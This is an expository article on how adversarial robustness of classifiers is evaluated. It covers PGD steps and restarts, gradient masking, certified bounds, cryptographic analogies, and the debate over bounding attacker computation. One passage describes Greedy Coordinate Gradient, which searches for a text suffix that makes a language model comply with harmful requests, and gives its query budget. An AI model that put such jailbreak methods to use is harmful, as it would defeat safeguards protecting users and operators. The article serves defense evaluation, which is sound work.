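# Attacker computation, iterations and restarts in adversarial threat models

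## How iterative attacks work and what they cost

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. The best-studied cases involve image classifiers. The MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) show a photograph of a pig that a network labels an airliner after an attacker has added noise too faint for a person to see. Random noise rarely has this effect, so the attacker has to search for the right change, which takes computation.

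Researchers who propose a defense against such inputs usually test it by running a search of this kind and counting how often the model withstands it. The test often runs for only 10 or 20 steps of a standard attack. The defense then fails when someone else attacks it for thousands of steps, or from thousands of starting points. Whether this refutes the defense depends on what its designers claimed, especially about the attacker's computing power. Some researchers hold that a defense should withstand an attacker with unlimited computation. Others would restrict the attacker to certain methods, measure security by the resources an attack requires, or look for the kind of computational hardness that cryptography relies on.

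### What a threat model fixes

A defense's threat model is the set of assumptions under which its designers claim it holds. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses, divides the threat model into the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label or one particular wrong label. In malware detection, it may be only to make a malicious program pass as harmless. Knowledge ranges from black-box access, where the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs, to white-box access, where the attacker knows the model, its weights and the defense. White-box access is the usual assumption for defenses, following the old rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

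For adversarial examples, the attacker's capabilities are defined mostly by how far they may change the input. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. For images, researchers most commonly measure distance as the largest change to any single pixel value, called the $\ell_\infty$ distance. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, they often set ε to 8/255. Each image has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 255, and the attacker may move each one up or down by at most 8.

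With these pieces in place, robustness has an exact definition. For a model $f$, a loss $L$ that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label, and a distance $D$, the worst-case loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x'\,:\,D(x,x')\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right].$$

The part inside the brackets finds the most damaging input within the budget for one image $x$ with correct label $y$, and the expectation averages over images. Robust accuracy applies the same idea to classification errors. It is the share of test images for which no input within the budget gets a wrong label.

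The formula has no term for computation. The maximum is a property of the model and the image, so its value is the same however long it takes to find. The taxonomy published by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also leaves out computing power. It lists six attacker capabilities: control over training data, labels, model parameters, test inputs and source code, and query access to the model.

An attack searches the permitted versions of an image for a bad one without trying them all. Trying them all would find the maximum, but there are too many. At a budget of 8/255, each colour value can take up to 17 settings, so a CIFAR-10 image has up to $17^{3072}$ permitted versions, a number with nearly 3,800 digits.

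### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks follow the gradient, the list of slopes that show whether raising each pixel's value would raise or lower the loss. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once, at the original image, and shifts every pixel by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. This works well only if the slopes at the original image still hold at the edge of the budget, and in a deep network they often do not.

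Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and looks at the slopes again before each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack for the field. Its update is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^{t}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right),$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, α for the step size and Π for the projection back into the budget. A run goes like this:

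1. Pick a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Run the model on that point to get the loss (the forward pass), then work backwards through the network to get the gradient (the backward pass).
3. Keep only the sign of each slope, and move every pixel by α in that direction.
4. Pull any pixel that has gone beyond ε back to the limit, and clip values that no image could have.
5. Repeat from the second item until the label changes, the loss stops rising or the allotted steps run out.

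Current papers still use short runs. In a typical example, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of how PGD moves through the space around an image, takes 20 steps of size ε/4 from three random starts and keeps the worst result for each image. At that step size a pixel can cross its whole permitted range in eight steps, so 20 steps leave some room to change direction, and the study's loss curves flattened before the end of the run. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) also uses 20 steps, with the same ratio of step size to budget. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) mainly uses 10 steps, which it justifies as the standard convention and a way to limit computation.

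A toy example shows how a short run can miss an adversarial example. An image has a single pixel of value 0, and the attack has a budget of 1 and a step size of 0.1. The classifier has two labels and its loss is measured in bits, so it errs exactly where the loss exceeds 1. The loss rises linearly from 0.2 at a pixel value of −1 to 0.8 at −0.45, falls linearly to 0.3 at 0.6, and rises linearly to 1.2 at 1, the upper limit of the budget. Every value above about 0.91 is then an adversarial example.

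Suppose PGD starts at the original value, 0. The loss rises to the left, so the pixel moves to −0.1, −0.2 and so on to −0.5, just past the peak. The slope there has the opposite sign, so the next step goes back to −0.4, and the one after that returns to −0.5. After ten steps the pixel is still alternating between these two values, on either side of a peak too low to cause an error, and ten thousand steps would end the same way. If PGD starts at 0.7 instead, the loss rises to the right, so the pixel moves to 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and the label flips on the third step. A fourth step would reach 1.1, and the projection would bring it back to 1.

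An attack can also fail because it takes too few steps. With a step size of 0.01 and a start at 0.65, the attack is already on the right slope but needs 27 steps to reach an error. If it stops after ten, the pixel has only reached 0.75. More steps would fix this, but they would not help a run stuck on the wrong peak.

The toy case makes PGD look more reliable than it is because, with two labels, the model errs exactly when the loss exceeds one bit. With more labels, the loss can exceed one bit while the model is still correct. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from CIFAR-10. One altered image left the correct label with a probability of 30% and spread the rest over the nine others, none above 20%, so the model still chose the correct label despite the high loss. A second altered version of the same photograph had a lower loss, with the correct label at 35%, but it fooled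 the model because a single wrong label received 57%. An attack that increases the loss can therefore reach a high value without causing an error.

### What restarts buy

In the toy case every start between 0.6 and 1 succeeds and every start to the left of 0.6 fails. A random start falls on the good side one time in five. If one run succeeds with probability $p$ and the starting points are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds is

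$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

In the toy case, five restarts succeed 67% of the time and ten succeed 89%. For a harder image with $p = 0.001$, ten restarts succeed about 1% of the time, 1,000 restarts 63%, and 10,000 restarts 99.995%. An evaluator who tried ten starts on such an image would almost certainly record it as robust.

The formula applies to each image separately, so the overall success rate of a single run doesn't show how much restarts would help. Suppose one run of PGD fools a model on 10% of test images. If the attack always succeeds on those images and never on the rest, restarts change nothing. If it instead has a 10% chance of succeeding on every image, 50 restarts would lower measured accuracy from 90% to about 0.5%. Independent starts also don't guarantee much variety, since points far apart in pixel space can produce nearly the same network output and lead to the same poor local maximum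 of the loss.

Mądry, Makelov and their co-authors trained a network to resist attack on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They then measured its accuracy across a small grid of attack steps and restarts, with a perturbation budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Steps | Restarts | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 | 98.8% |
| Fast gradient sign | 1 | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
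| PGD | 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Increasing the attack from 40 gradients to 2,000 lowered the model's accuracy under attack by 3.9 percentage points. The longer attack weakened this defense but did not break it, though accuracy was still falling slowly at the largest setting.

### Counting the cost

The computation needed to attack one image is the number of steps, times the number of restarts, times the number of different attacks, times the computation per step. Liu and colleagues found that total computation grows almost linearly with the number of steps for the four gradient-based attacks they compared.

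Each PGD step consists of one forward and one backward pass. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in computing, estimates that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass in most layers of a network. That figure is for training, where the backward pass also computes how to change the weights. An attacker can skip that computation, which brings the two passes closer to equal. A PGD step therefore takes as much computation as two to three forward passes.

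Steps of different attacks can take different amounts of computation. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack on language models, searches for a string of text that makes a model comply with a harmful request. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) counts one backward pass and 128 forward passes for each step, because the attack tries 128 candidate strings before settling on one. Labels in papers can also be misleading about computation. The attack labelled "PGD-10 × 5" in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* takes about 100 gradients, rather than the 50 its label suggests, because the five restarts are repeated at two step sizes. One remedy is to measure all attacks in the same units. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark for comparing attacks, allows each one 2,000 queries to the model and reports forward and backward passes separately.

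Using several attacks takes more computation but usually breaks more images, because the attacks fail on different ones. An image counts as broken if any attack breaks it, and tools such as SecML-Torch's *Restarts and Ensembles* apply the same rule to repeated runs of PGD. In one test by Liu and colleagues, PGD broke 56.55% of images and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses a different loss, broke 56.28%. Together they broke 58.12%, because the two sets of broken images overlapped heavily but not entirely. Ready-made ensembles such as AutoAttack use this approach.

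The number of gradients needed per image is the product of steps, starts and attacks, so it grows quickly. A test with 20 steps, one start and one attack needs 20 gradients per image, while a test with 1,000 steps, 100 restarts and four attacks needs 400,000. On a machine that computes 5,000 gradients a second, the first test would take 40 seconds for 10,000 images and the second a little over nine days. In practice, evaluators save some of this time by dropping each image once an attack has succeeded on it.

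But the nine days are the evaluator's computing time. An attacker who cares about a single image can run the heavy attack on it in 80 seconds on the same machine. Evaluators therefore have a practical reason to keep attacks short that most attackers do not share.

### Gradient masking and the two bounds

Gradient-based attacks depend on the gradient pointing toward adversarial examples. Sometimes it doesn't, even though such examples exist, which researchers call gradient masking.

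The toy case can show this too if we add a "defense" that rounds the pixel to the nearest 0.25 before the classifier receives it. A tiny change to the pixel now almost never changes the output, so the slope is zero nearly everywhere and PGD stays where it started. It succeeds only if the random start is already an adversarial example, which happens one time in sixteen. The defense makes the model slightly worse, since rounding sends everything above 0.875 to 1, where the classifier errs, but the model appears much more robust when measured by PGD.

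An attacker who knows about the rounding can get past it by running the forward pass unchanged and ignoring the rounding on the backward pass. Starting from 0.7, this finds an error in two steps. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced the general form of this method. The paper examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference, that were presented as robust to white-box attacks but had no proof. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random, or too large or small to use. The paper's attacks, adapted to each defense and run for between 100 and 10,000 steps, broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Against random gradients, for example, the attacker averages over many draws, and each extra draw adds a forward and backward pass to the step.

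An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists or because the attack did not find one. A successful attack proves that one exists. Attacks therefore give an upper bound on robust accuracy. If PGD breaks 40 images out of 100, true robust accuracy is at most 60%, and further attacks can lower that bound but not raise it.

A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof, called a certificate, that no change to a given image within the budget alters the model's answer. If certificates cover 25 of the same 100 images, and the model labels those 25 correctly, robust accuracy is at least 25%, and the remaining 35 images are undecided. A certificate rules out any adversarial example within the budget, so it holds however much computation the attacker has. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that proofs were often intractable even for networks of modest size, and that the best unproven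 defenses appeared far more robust than any with a certificate. They added that certificates guarantee nothing about images that weren't checked. Most published robustness figures are therefore upper bounds, and their usefulness depends on how thoroughly the model was attacked.

### How cryptographers bound an attacker

Cryptography has a well-developed way of including computation in a threat model. An attacker who can try every key can break almost any encryption scheme with a short key, so cryptographers measure how much work an attack takes rather than requiring security against unlimited computation. This amount, called the work factor, is based on the best known attack, so it can drop suddenly when someone finds a better one.

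Key length shows why the approach can succeed. A 56-bit key, the length used in the old US Data Encryption Standard, has about $7 \times 10^{16}$ possible values. A machine that tests a trillion keys a second can try them all in 20 hours. A 128-bit key has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values, and the same machine would need about ten billion billion years. Each added bit doubles the attacker's work but adds almost none for the defender. Key length is an example of a security parameter, a number the defender can raise with little extra work while the computation needed for the best known attack grows exponentially.

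Formally, an attacker is polynomially bounded if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the security parameter $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^5$, regardless of the particular machine or its speed. A scheme is secure if every such attacker's chance of success shrinks faster than one over any power of $n$. The definition describes what happens as $n$ grows, so it does not distinguish 20 steps from 20,000, since a polynomially bounded attacker can run any fixed number of steps.

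When Mądry and colleagues proposed a limit on attackers of neural networks, they compared it to the polynomially bounded adversary of cryptography. They limited the attacker to the information that gradients provide rather than limiting its running time, because too little is known about how hard the relevant problems in machine learning are.

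## The case for leaving the attacker's computation unbounded

The dominant view among researchers who test defenses is that a threat model should not limit the attacker's computation. This view starts from what designers of defenses usually claim. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner give an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy within an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.031 (about 8/255 for pixel values between 0 and 1), against an attacker with full white-box access. The claim specifies how far the attacker may change the image and what the attacker knows, but not how many steps the attacker may take.

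### A claim about what exists

A claim of this kind is about which inputs exist. For one image $x$ with correct label $y$, the designers are claiming that

$$\text{there is no } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon \text{ and } f(x+\delta)\neq y.$$

A single such δ refutes the claim for that image. Finding it may take days, but checking it takes one forward pass and one distance measurement. Likewise, producing a factor refutes the claim that a number is prime, however long the search took. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which deals with attacks that reword a text, also treats a successful attack as a witness to the vulnerability that needs no further theory.

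On this view, a longer attack doesn't change which images the attacker may use. Suppose a model keeps 60% accuracy after 20 steps and 35% after 5,000. Both attacks searched the same set of permitted images, so the model was already wrong somewhere in that set for the 25% of test images that only the longer attack broke. Doubling ε would add images that the designers never made a claim about, so a failure on one of those would not count against them.

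In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) build a testing method on this idea. Their attacks search for the smallest change that fools the model. The true minimum is never larger than the distance an attack finds, so the smallest distance found across several attacks is the closest estimate. They treat computation as a setting of the test. With distance measured as the sum of all pixel changes, their attack ensembles came at least as close to the worst case as AutoAttack on 8 of 13 defenses when each ensemble had 4,000 queries per image, and on all 13 when it had 12,000.

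A defense can withstand an attacker with unlimited computation if no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget, which is what certified defenses aim to prove. The standard is hard to meet and even harder to verify, but this possibility answers the objection that no defense could ever meet it. *JumpReLU* (2019), which proposes a defense, raises that objection when it calls any defense easy to break given unlimited time and computation, and it counts it as a gain that attackers need more iterations.

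### Models that only hide their errors

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave a name to the gap between what exists and what an attack finds. They write $L(\theta)$ for a model's true adversarial risk, its average loss on the worst permitted inputs, and $\hat L(\theta,f)$ for its loss on the inputs that a particular attack $f$ finds. The model's obscurity to that attack is the difference:

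$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta,f)=L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta,f).$$

If the loss counts errors, a model that misclassifies 25% of images under a given attack but has adversarial examples for 90% of images has an obscurity of 65 percentage points. Nobody can compute this number directly, because nobody knows $L$. But a better attack gives a lower bound on it, and Uesato and colleagues used better attacks to measure how much earlier tests had missed.

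| Defense | Dataset and ε | Accuracy, earlier type of test | Accuracy, better attack | Obscurity, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | about 10% | at least 65 |
| Denoising network | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% | 75 |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | about 1% | at least 35 |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% | 15 |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | just under 47% | close to 0 found |

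PixelDefend cleans each image before classifying it by shifting the pixels towards values that a model of natural images considers likely. The earlier test used images that fooled the same network without the cleaning step, and cleaning undid most of their effect. Uesato and colleagues attacked the whole system, including the cleaning step. They could not get a useful gradient through the long cleaning procedure, so they estimated the gradient by comparing the loss at pairs of nearby points in random directions.

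The results were very different for adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. PGD failed and the gradient-free attack succeeded on only 0.2% of images. Uesato and colleagues called this evidence "far from conclusive", but it suggests that PGD was already finding most of the adversarial examples there were to find.

They differ most from anyone who would measure security by the attacker's effort in how they treat the computation an attack needs. Attacking PixelDefend took a lot of computation, since every query had to run the cleaning procedure. They counted this as a further source of obscurity, because a larger run might find still more adversarial examples. They preferred models they called transparent, for which some efficient attack finds nearly all the errors. If finding a defense's errors takes a lot of computation, its own designers also struggle to find them,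 and can't tell before deployment how badly the system might fail. Such a defense also hinders adversarial training, which needs a supply of adversarial examples that take little computation to generate.

Running an attack for more steps can close only part of the gap between true and measured risk. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) divides this gap into several parts. One arises because attacks maximise a smooth loss as a stand-in for the number of errors. Another, close to what Uesato and colleagues call obscurity, arises because the attack fails to find the maximum of that loss. More steps can reduce the second part but do little about the first, as with the CIFAR-10 photograph whose correct label still scored highest despite a high loss.

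### What 900 more steps cost

The existence argument does not imply a particular number of steps, but the advice that followed from it included one. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini (2018) suggested 1,000 iterations as a safe starting point and saw "no reasonable threat model" that would allow an attacker 10 or 100 iterations but forbid 1,000. The same year, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also called it "not meaningful" to restrict an attacker artificially to fewer than several thousand iterations. They wrote that a defense is no more robust when adversarial examples against it take ten seconds to generate than when they take one.

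Carlini later marked the 2018 page as out of date and directed readers to the longer guide he wrote with colleagues. The guide softens the sentence to "few reasonable threat models", without specifying there which ones. It also acknowledges that a careful evaluator can attack a model properly in very few steps, but cites a case in which white-box gradient descent needed a million.

The computation an attacker would need can be worked out for WRN-28-10, a wide residual network that researchers often use on CIFAR-10. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) lists 5.20 billion operations for one forward pass, counting a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation. Counting them separately gives 10.4 billion, close to the 10.49 billion that *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) reports for a network of this type.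 A PGD step takes at most about as much computation as three forward passes, or 31 billion operations.

The table assumes a GPU that sustains 40 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, peaks at about four times that speed in a common reduced-precision format.

| Steps | Operations per image | GPU time per image | GPU time for 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.6 trillion | 0.016 seconds | 2.6 minutes |
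| 100 | 3.1 trillion | 0.08 seconds | 13 minutes |
| 1,000 | 31 trillion | 0.8 seconds | 2 hours 10 minutes |

Going from 100 steps to 1,000 therefore adds about 0.7 seconds of GPU time per image. If a GPU rents for two dollars an hour, that is about four cents per hundred images, or four dollars for the whole test set. These times hold only if the GPU processes many images at once. An attacker with a single image would leave most of the chip idle and might wait about 20 seconds.

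Extra attack steps take less time on a smaller network. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) reports 0.122 seconds per batch of 128 images for adversarial training of ResNet-18 on one A100. If each batch took ten attack steps and one training step, a common arrangement, the GPU computed about 11,500 gradients a second. At that rate, 900 extra steps would take 0.08 seconds per image, or 13 minutes for the full test set.

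Researchers also run much longer attacks. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) ran PGD with 10,000 restarts of 40 steps each, or 400,000 gradients per image, on networks for CIFAR-10 and two other datasets. At the speed assumed above, an attack of that length would take a little over five minutes per image on WRN-28-10. It is hard to describe an attacker who has a GPU and the weights of a CIFAR-10 network and can run 100 steps but not 1,000.

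But the argument that attacks take little computation depends on the size of the model. Attacks on language models take more. In its original setting, Greedy Coordinate Gradient runs 500 steps with 512 queries each, so it makes 256,000 queries to optimise a suffix of 20 tokens (short pieces of text). *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) still assumes an attacker with large computational resources. Its stated aim is to find out whether a defense is effective, rather than how hard it is to break. It makes an exception for problems as hard as those in cryptography, but not for a defense that a GPU cluster can break in 24 hours. For language models, then, the case for leaving computation unbounded has to rest on what the defense's designers claimed, or on a belief that serious attackers will pay for the computation.

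### Whether a step count can be a threat model

Carlini and colleagues also say that anyone who attacks a defense must keep to the threat model its designers state. If the designers claim robustness to changes of up to 1.5 in straight-line ($\ell_2$) distance, an adversarial example outside that limit may be worth knowing about, but it does not break the defense. A 1,000-step attack would therefore appear not to count against a defense whose designers claim only that it is "robust to 20-step PGD".

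Specifying "20-step PGD" fixes the loss, the update rule and the step size as well as the amount of computation. An attacker who can compute 20 gradients could, with no more computation, use a different loss, shrink the step size towards the end, or attack a similar network and carry the result over. A claim of robustness to 20-step PGD covers none of these attacks. Carlini and colleagues rule out such claims when they write that a threat model must not constrain the approach an attacker takes.

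In 2018, Carlini gave the example of a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places. If its designer learns that attackers shift the letters back by 13, the designer can stop them by shifting 14 places instead. The new cipher resists the old attack but is no more secure than the original.

The designers could fix the claim by limiting the attacker's work instead of the method. It would then say that no attacker who computes at most 20 gradients, in any way, can fool the model. This has the form of a threat model, since it describes a capability and an experiment could prove it wrong. Including computation also has precedent. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists computational effort among an attacker's capabilities, along with knowledge and perturbation constraints, and *Risk Under Pressure* compares attacks on language models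 by the operations they use.

However, the revised claim is hard to support. A run of 20-step PGD tests only one way of using 20 gradients, so the designers would need to search for the best way, which could take far more than 20 gradients. An attacker could do this search in advance, perhaps by computing one pattern that fools the model on many images, then adding it to a new image without computing more gradients. The designers would have to decide whether such preparation counts towards the limit.

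Limits on a white-box attacker's iterations are also unenforceable, because the attacker runs the model on their own machine. When a model is behind a server, the operator can count queries and refuse more, so a threat model for black-box attacks can include a query limit. Carlini and colleagues mention one among the possible forms of black-box access. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, similarly argues that attackers should be free to run more local iterations when that helps, and that any limit, such as total time, should come from the scenario under study.

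A defender might answer that ε is just as artificial as a limit on computation, so researchers who accept one should accept the other. Real attackers are free to make large changes, and Carlini and colleagues admit that the usual distance limits match real threats poorly.

One reason to limit the size of the change (ε) but not the attacker's computation is that ε keeps the correct label fixed. Without that limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, and a changed prediction would be correct. Removing the limit on computation doesn't cause this problem, because the permitted images and their correct labels stay the same.

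The other part concerns what a failed test rules out. *Position* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) describes robustness to small changes as necessary but not sufficient, since a model that fails there has little hope against a freer attacker. A 20-step attack has some use as a first hurdle for the same reason. But researchers cleared that hurdle long ago, while *Position* regards robustness to small changes as largely unsolved. Carlini wrote in 2018 that well over half of some 200 papers on defenses already contained a defense that worked against attackers confined to existing algorithms. Another defense that survives a standard short attack adds little to that.

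So a long attack refutes a claim of robustness within ε, even if the designers tested their defense with only 20 steps. If they had stated and defended a limit on total computation, a longer attack would fall outside their threat model and, by the rule of Carlini and colleagues, would not count as a break. The dispute would be about whether any attacker worth worrying about is bound by that limit.

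### Whom the test is for

Carlini and colleagues give three reasons for studying robustness, and some support unbounded computation better than others. The first is to stop real attackers, who may want to get a malicious file past a detector or a banned image past a filter. Real attackers have budgets and deadlines, so this reason allows a limit on computation, but designers would have to base the limit on the attacker's circumstances rather than on how long the evaluator is willing to wait. Someone who must alter live video at 30 frames a second has 33 milliseconds per frame, enough for perhaps a step or two of PGD on a network like WRN-28-10. Someone uploading a single photograph can spend hours on it. Work-factor arguments raise the question of whether a defender should count the attacker's effort as security at all.

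The second motive is to learn how a system behaves in the worst case, even if no one is expected to attack it. Random testing is likely to miss rare failures; if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of revealing it. An attack deliberately searches for such failures, and if a powerful attack finds none, the designers have some reason to trust the system under ordinary disturbances. Limiting the attacker's computation only weakens that reason.

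An input found only after 10,000 restarts may be so rare that no natural disturbance would ever produce it, so someone worried about fog or camera noise might reasonably care less about it. This slightly supports limiting the attacker's computation. But that person needs to know how common the bad inputs are, and the number of steps in an attack is a poor measure of this, because gradient masking can hide common errors as well as rare ones.

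The third motive is to compare machines with people. Tiny changes to an image rarely seem to stop people from recognizing it, but they can reduce the accuracy of a network that normally outperforms people to chance. Limiting the attacker's computation would make that gap look smaller without making the network more robust. The comparison is not quite even, because nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system, so people have faced only weaker attacks. Carlini and colleagues note that people do appear vulnerable to some adversarial examples when they have little time to look. These are reasons to test people harder or to match the conditions on both sides, but not to report a network's score after 20 steps as its robustness.

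Carlini and colleagues write that evaluators, whatever their motive for testing, should assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary who spends as much time as it takes to develop the best attack. This assumption follows from the purpose of the test for the second and third motives. For the first, it is a cautious default that a designer with good evidence about the attackers could depart from.

### An unbounded claim and a finite test

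Every evaluator has to stop an attack at some point, and the usual advice is to check that doubling the number of steps no longer makes the attack succeed on more images. Stopping does not limit the attacker's computation in the threat model, because the computation used in a test describes how thoroughly the evaluator searched.

Evaluators can report the threat model separately from the search they ran. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* recommends publishing a failed attack together with its search procedure. For an image classifier, the report might list a white-box attacker, an ε of 8/255, and 54% accuracy after 1,000 steps of PGD from ten random starts. The first two items are the threat model, and the rest is a measurement that sets an upper bound of 54% on robust accuracy.

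If a later attack lowers the accuracy to 41%, the earlier measurement of 54% is still correct. The new attack refutes the claim that the model's robust accuracy is 54%, which is how readers tend to interpret such figures and how designers often present them. The size of the drop also matters. Longer attacks on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues lowered its reported accuracy but left most of the claimed robustness intact, while PixelDefend lost almost all of its claimed robustness when its accuracy fell from 75% to about 10%.

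## The case for limiting the attacker to gradient-based methods

A designer who finds the unbounded attacker too strong could limit what the attacker learns about the model instead of how long the attacker works. Mądry and colleagues proposed this in 2017 with their "first-order adversary", which uses only first-order information, meaning the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. PGD, the fast gradient sign method and the Carlini-Wagner attack all belong to this class. The class excludes attackers who use second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes from point to point, and attackers who give the network's weights to an exact solver.

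The argument for limiting the attacker to first-order methods was practical, because machine learning researchers use these methods for the vast majority of their optimisation problems, including training deep networks. A defense that stopped every first-order attacker would have stopped nearly every attack known at the time.

Designers can't test a defense against every gradient-based method, so Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients would not find significantly better local maxima of the loss than PGD does. If so, a network that is robust to PGD is robust to all such attackers, and PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary.

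Robustness to a weaker gradient-based attack does not guarantee robustness to a stronger one. Mądry and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network on images made with the fast gradient sign method. It classified 95.1% of images correctly under that attack and 0.0% under seven steps of PGD. They conjecture that no gradient-based attack will cause a similar collapse in PGD-trained networks.

### The evidence from 100,000 random starts

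Finding the worst image within the budget means maximising a function with many separate peaks. Earlier researchers had considered this intractable and used a linear approximation of the loss. Mądry and colleagues took five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each, and ran it until the loss stopped rising. They did this for both normally and adversarially trained networks.

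For each image and network, the final losses of the PGD runs fell within a narrow range, with no outliers. In separate plots of 20 runs per image, the loss levelled off after a few steps. PGD was finding many different peaks of nearly the same height, since the runs' end points lay about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the loss dipped along the line between any two of them.

If the peaks are about equally high, restarts add little. Suppose a two-label model errs when the loss exceeds 1 bit, and the final losses for one image follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.60 bits and a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest loss would average 0.63 bits over ten runs and only 0.69 over 100,000, so every run would fail. With a mean of 1.2 bits, the first run would almost certainly succeed. Restarts matter only for images whose final losses straddle the threshold. Extra steps also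 help little once a run's loss has levelled off, because the run has already reached a peak about as high as any other PGD would find. A 20-step test would then be adequate, provided that the loss levels off within 20 steps.

Other attacks in the same paper gave similar results. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, 20 steps of PGD reduced accuracy from 87.3% to 45.8%, while 30 steps with the Carlini-Wagner loss reduced it to 46.8%. On MNIST, 40 steps from one starting point left accuracy at 93.2% with PGD, 94.0% with the Carlini-Wagner loss, and 92.7% with an attack aimed at a particular wrong label.

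The MNIST results fit this argument less well, since running the attack from 20 starting points caused errors on about 3% of the images the model had classified correctly under a single run.

A plateau is also weak evidence on its own, because PGD can stop making progress on a vulnerable model as well as a robust one. In the toy case, the pixel that alternates between −0.5 and −0.4 has a flat loss curve, although an adversarial example exists at the other end of the budget. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* compared loss curves on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, and found them much alike for adversarially trained models with substantially different robust accuracy. The step at which the label first changed distinguished the models better.

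### Where the cryptographic analogy fails

Unlike the attacker in cryptography, the first-order adversary is restricted in method but not in running time. An attacker who runs PGD for 20 steps and one who runs it for a million both belong to the class, so a designer who adopts this threat model can't dismiss a 10,000-step attack as outside it. The short test is adequate only if the conjecture holds for the model being tested, and a longer PGD run that breaks many more images is evidence that it doesn't hold.

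Without a time limit, restricting the attacker to first-order methods excludes very little. An attacker who keeps restarting PGD from random points will eventually start inside any region of misclassified images, however small, and so will find essentially everything that an unbounded attacker finds. The conjecture therefore needs a time limit to be meaningful. Mądry and colleagues come close to giving one when they write that better maxima seem "hard to find with first order methods", but they do not say how much computation finding them would take.

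Restricting the attacker to gradients of the model's own loss also favors defenses that mask gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got past defenses like the rounding in the toy case by taking the gradient of a slightly different function. A strict reading of the threat model would forbid this, although any attacker with the model's code can do it.

Nor is the line between first-order and second-order information sharp. An attacker can estimate how the gradient changes in a direction $v$ by comparing two gradients a small distance $h$ apart:

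$$\nabla^2 L(x)\,v\approx\frac{\nabla L(x+hv)-\nabla L(x)}{h}.$$

Some researchers consider second-order information useful against adversarially trained models. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) argues that adversarial training often flattens the loss around natural images, which makes the gradient uninformative, and proposes an attack that approximates the best second-order direction. *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning* (2022) reports high success rates for another second-order attack on models trained against PGD. An attacker can estimate second-order information by comparing gradients, so a threat model that allows gradients but forbids comparing them would be hard to justify.

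The proposal also lacks a security parameter. The closest equivalent is network size, which Mądry and colleagues found to be important for robustness. But making the layers of their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network ten times wider only raised its accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.7% to 45.8%. The wider network still misclassified more than half of the test images under this attack, so widening it did far less for security than lengthening a cryptographic key does.

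### What five images can rule out

For the five images themselves, 100,000 starts are strong evidence against much higher peaks, except those that very few starts would reach. If one start in 10,000 led to such a peak, the chance of missing it every time would be about 0.005%. That chance would be 37% at one start in 100,000 and 90% at one in a million.

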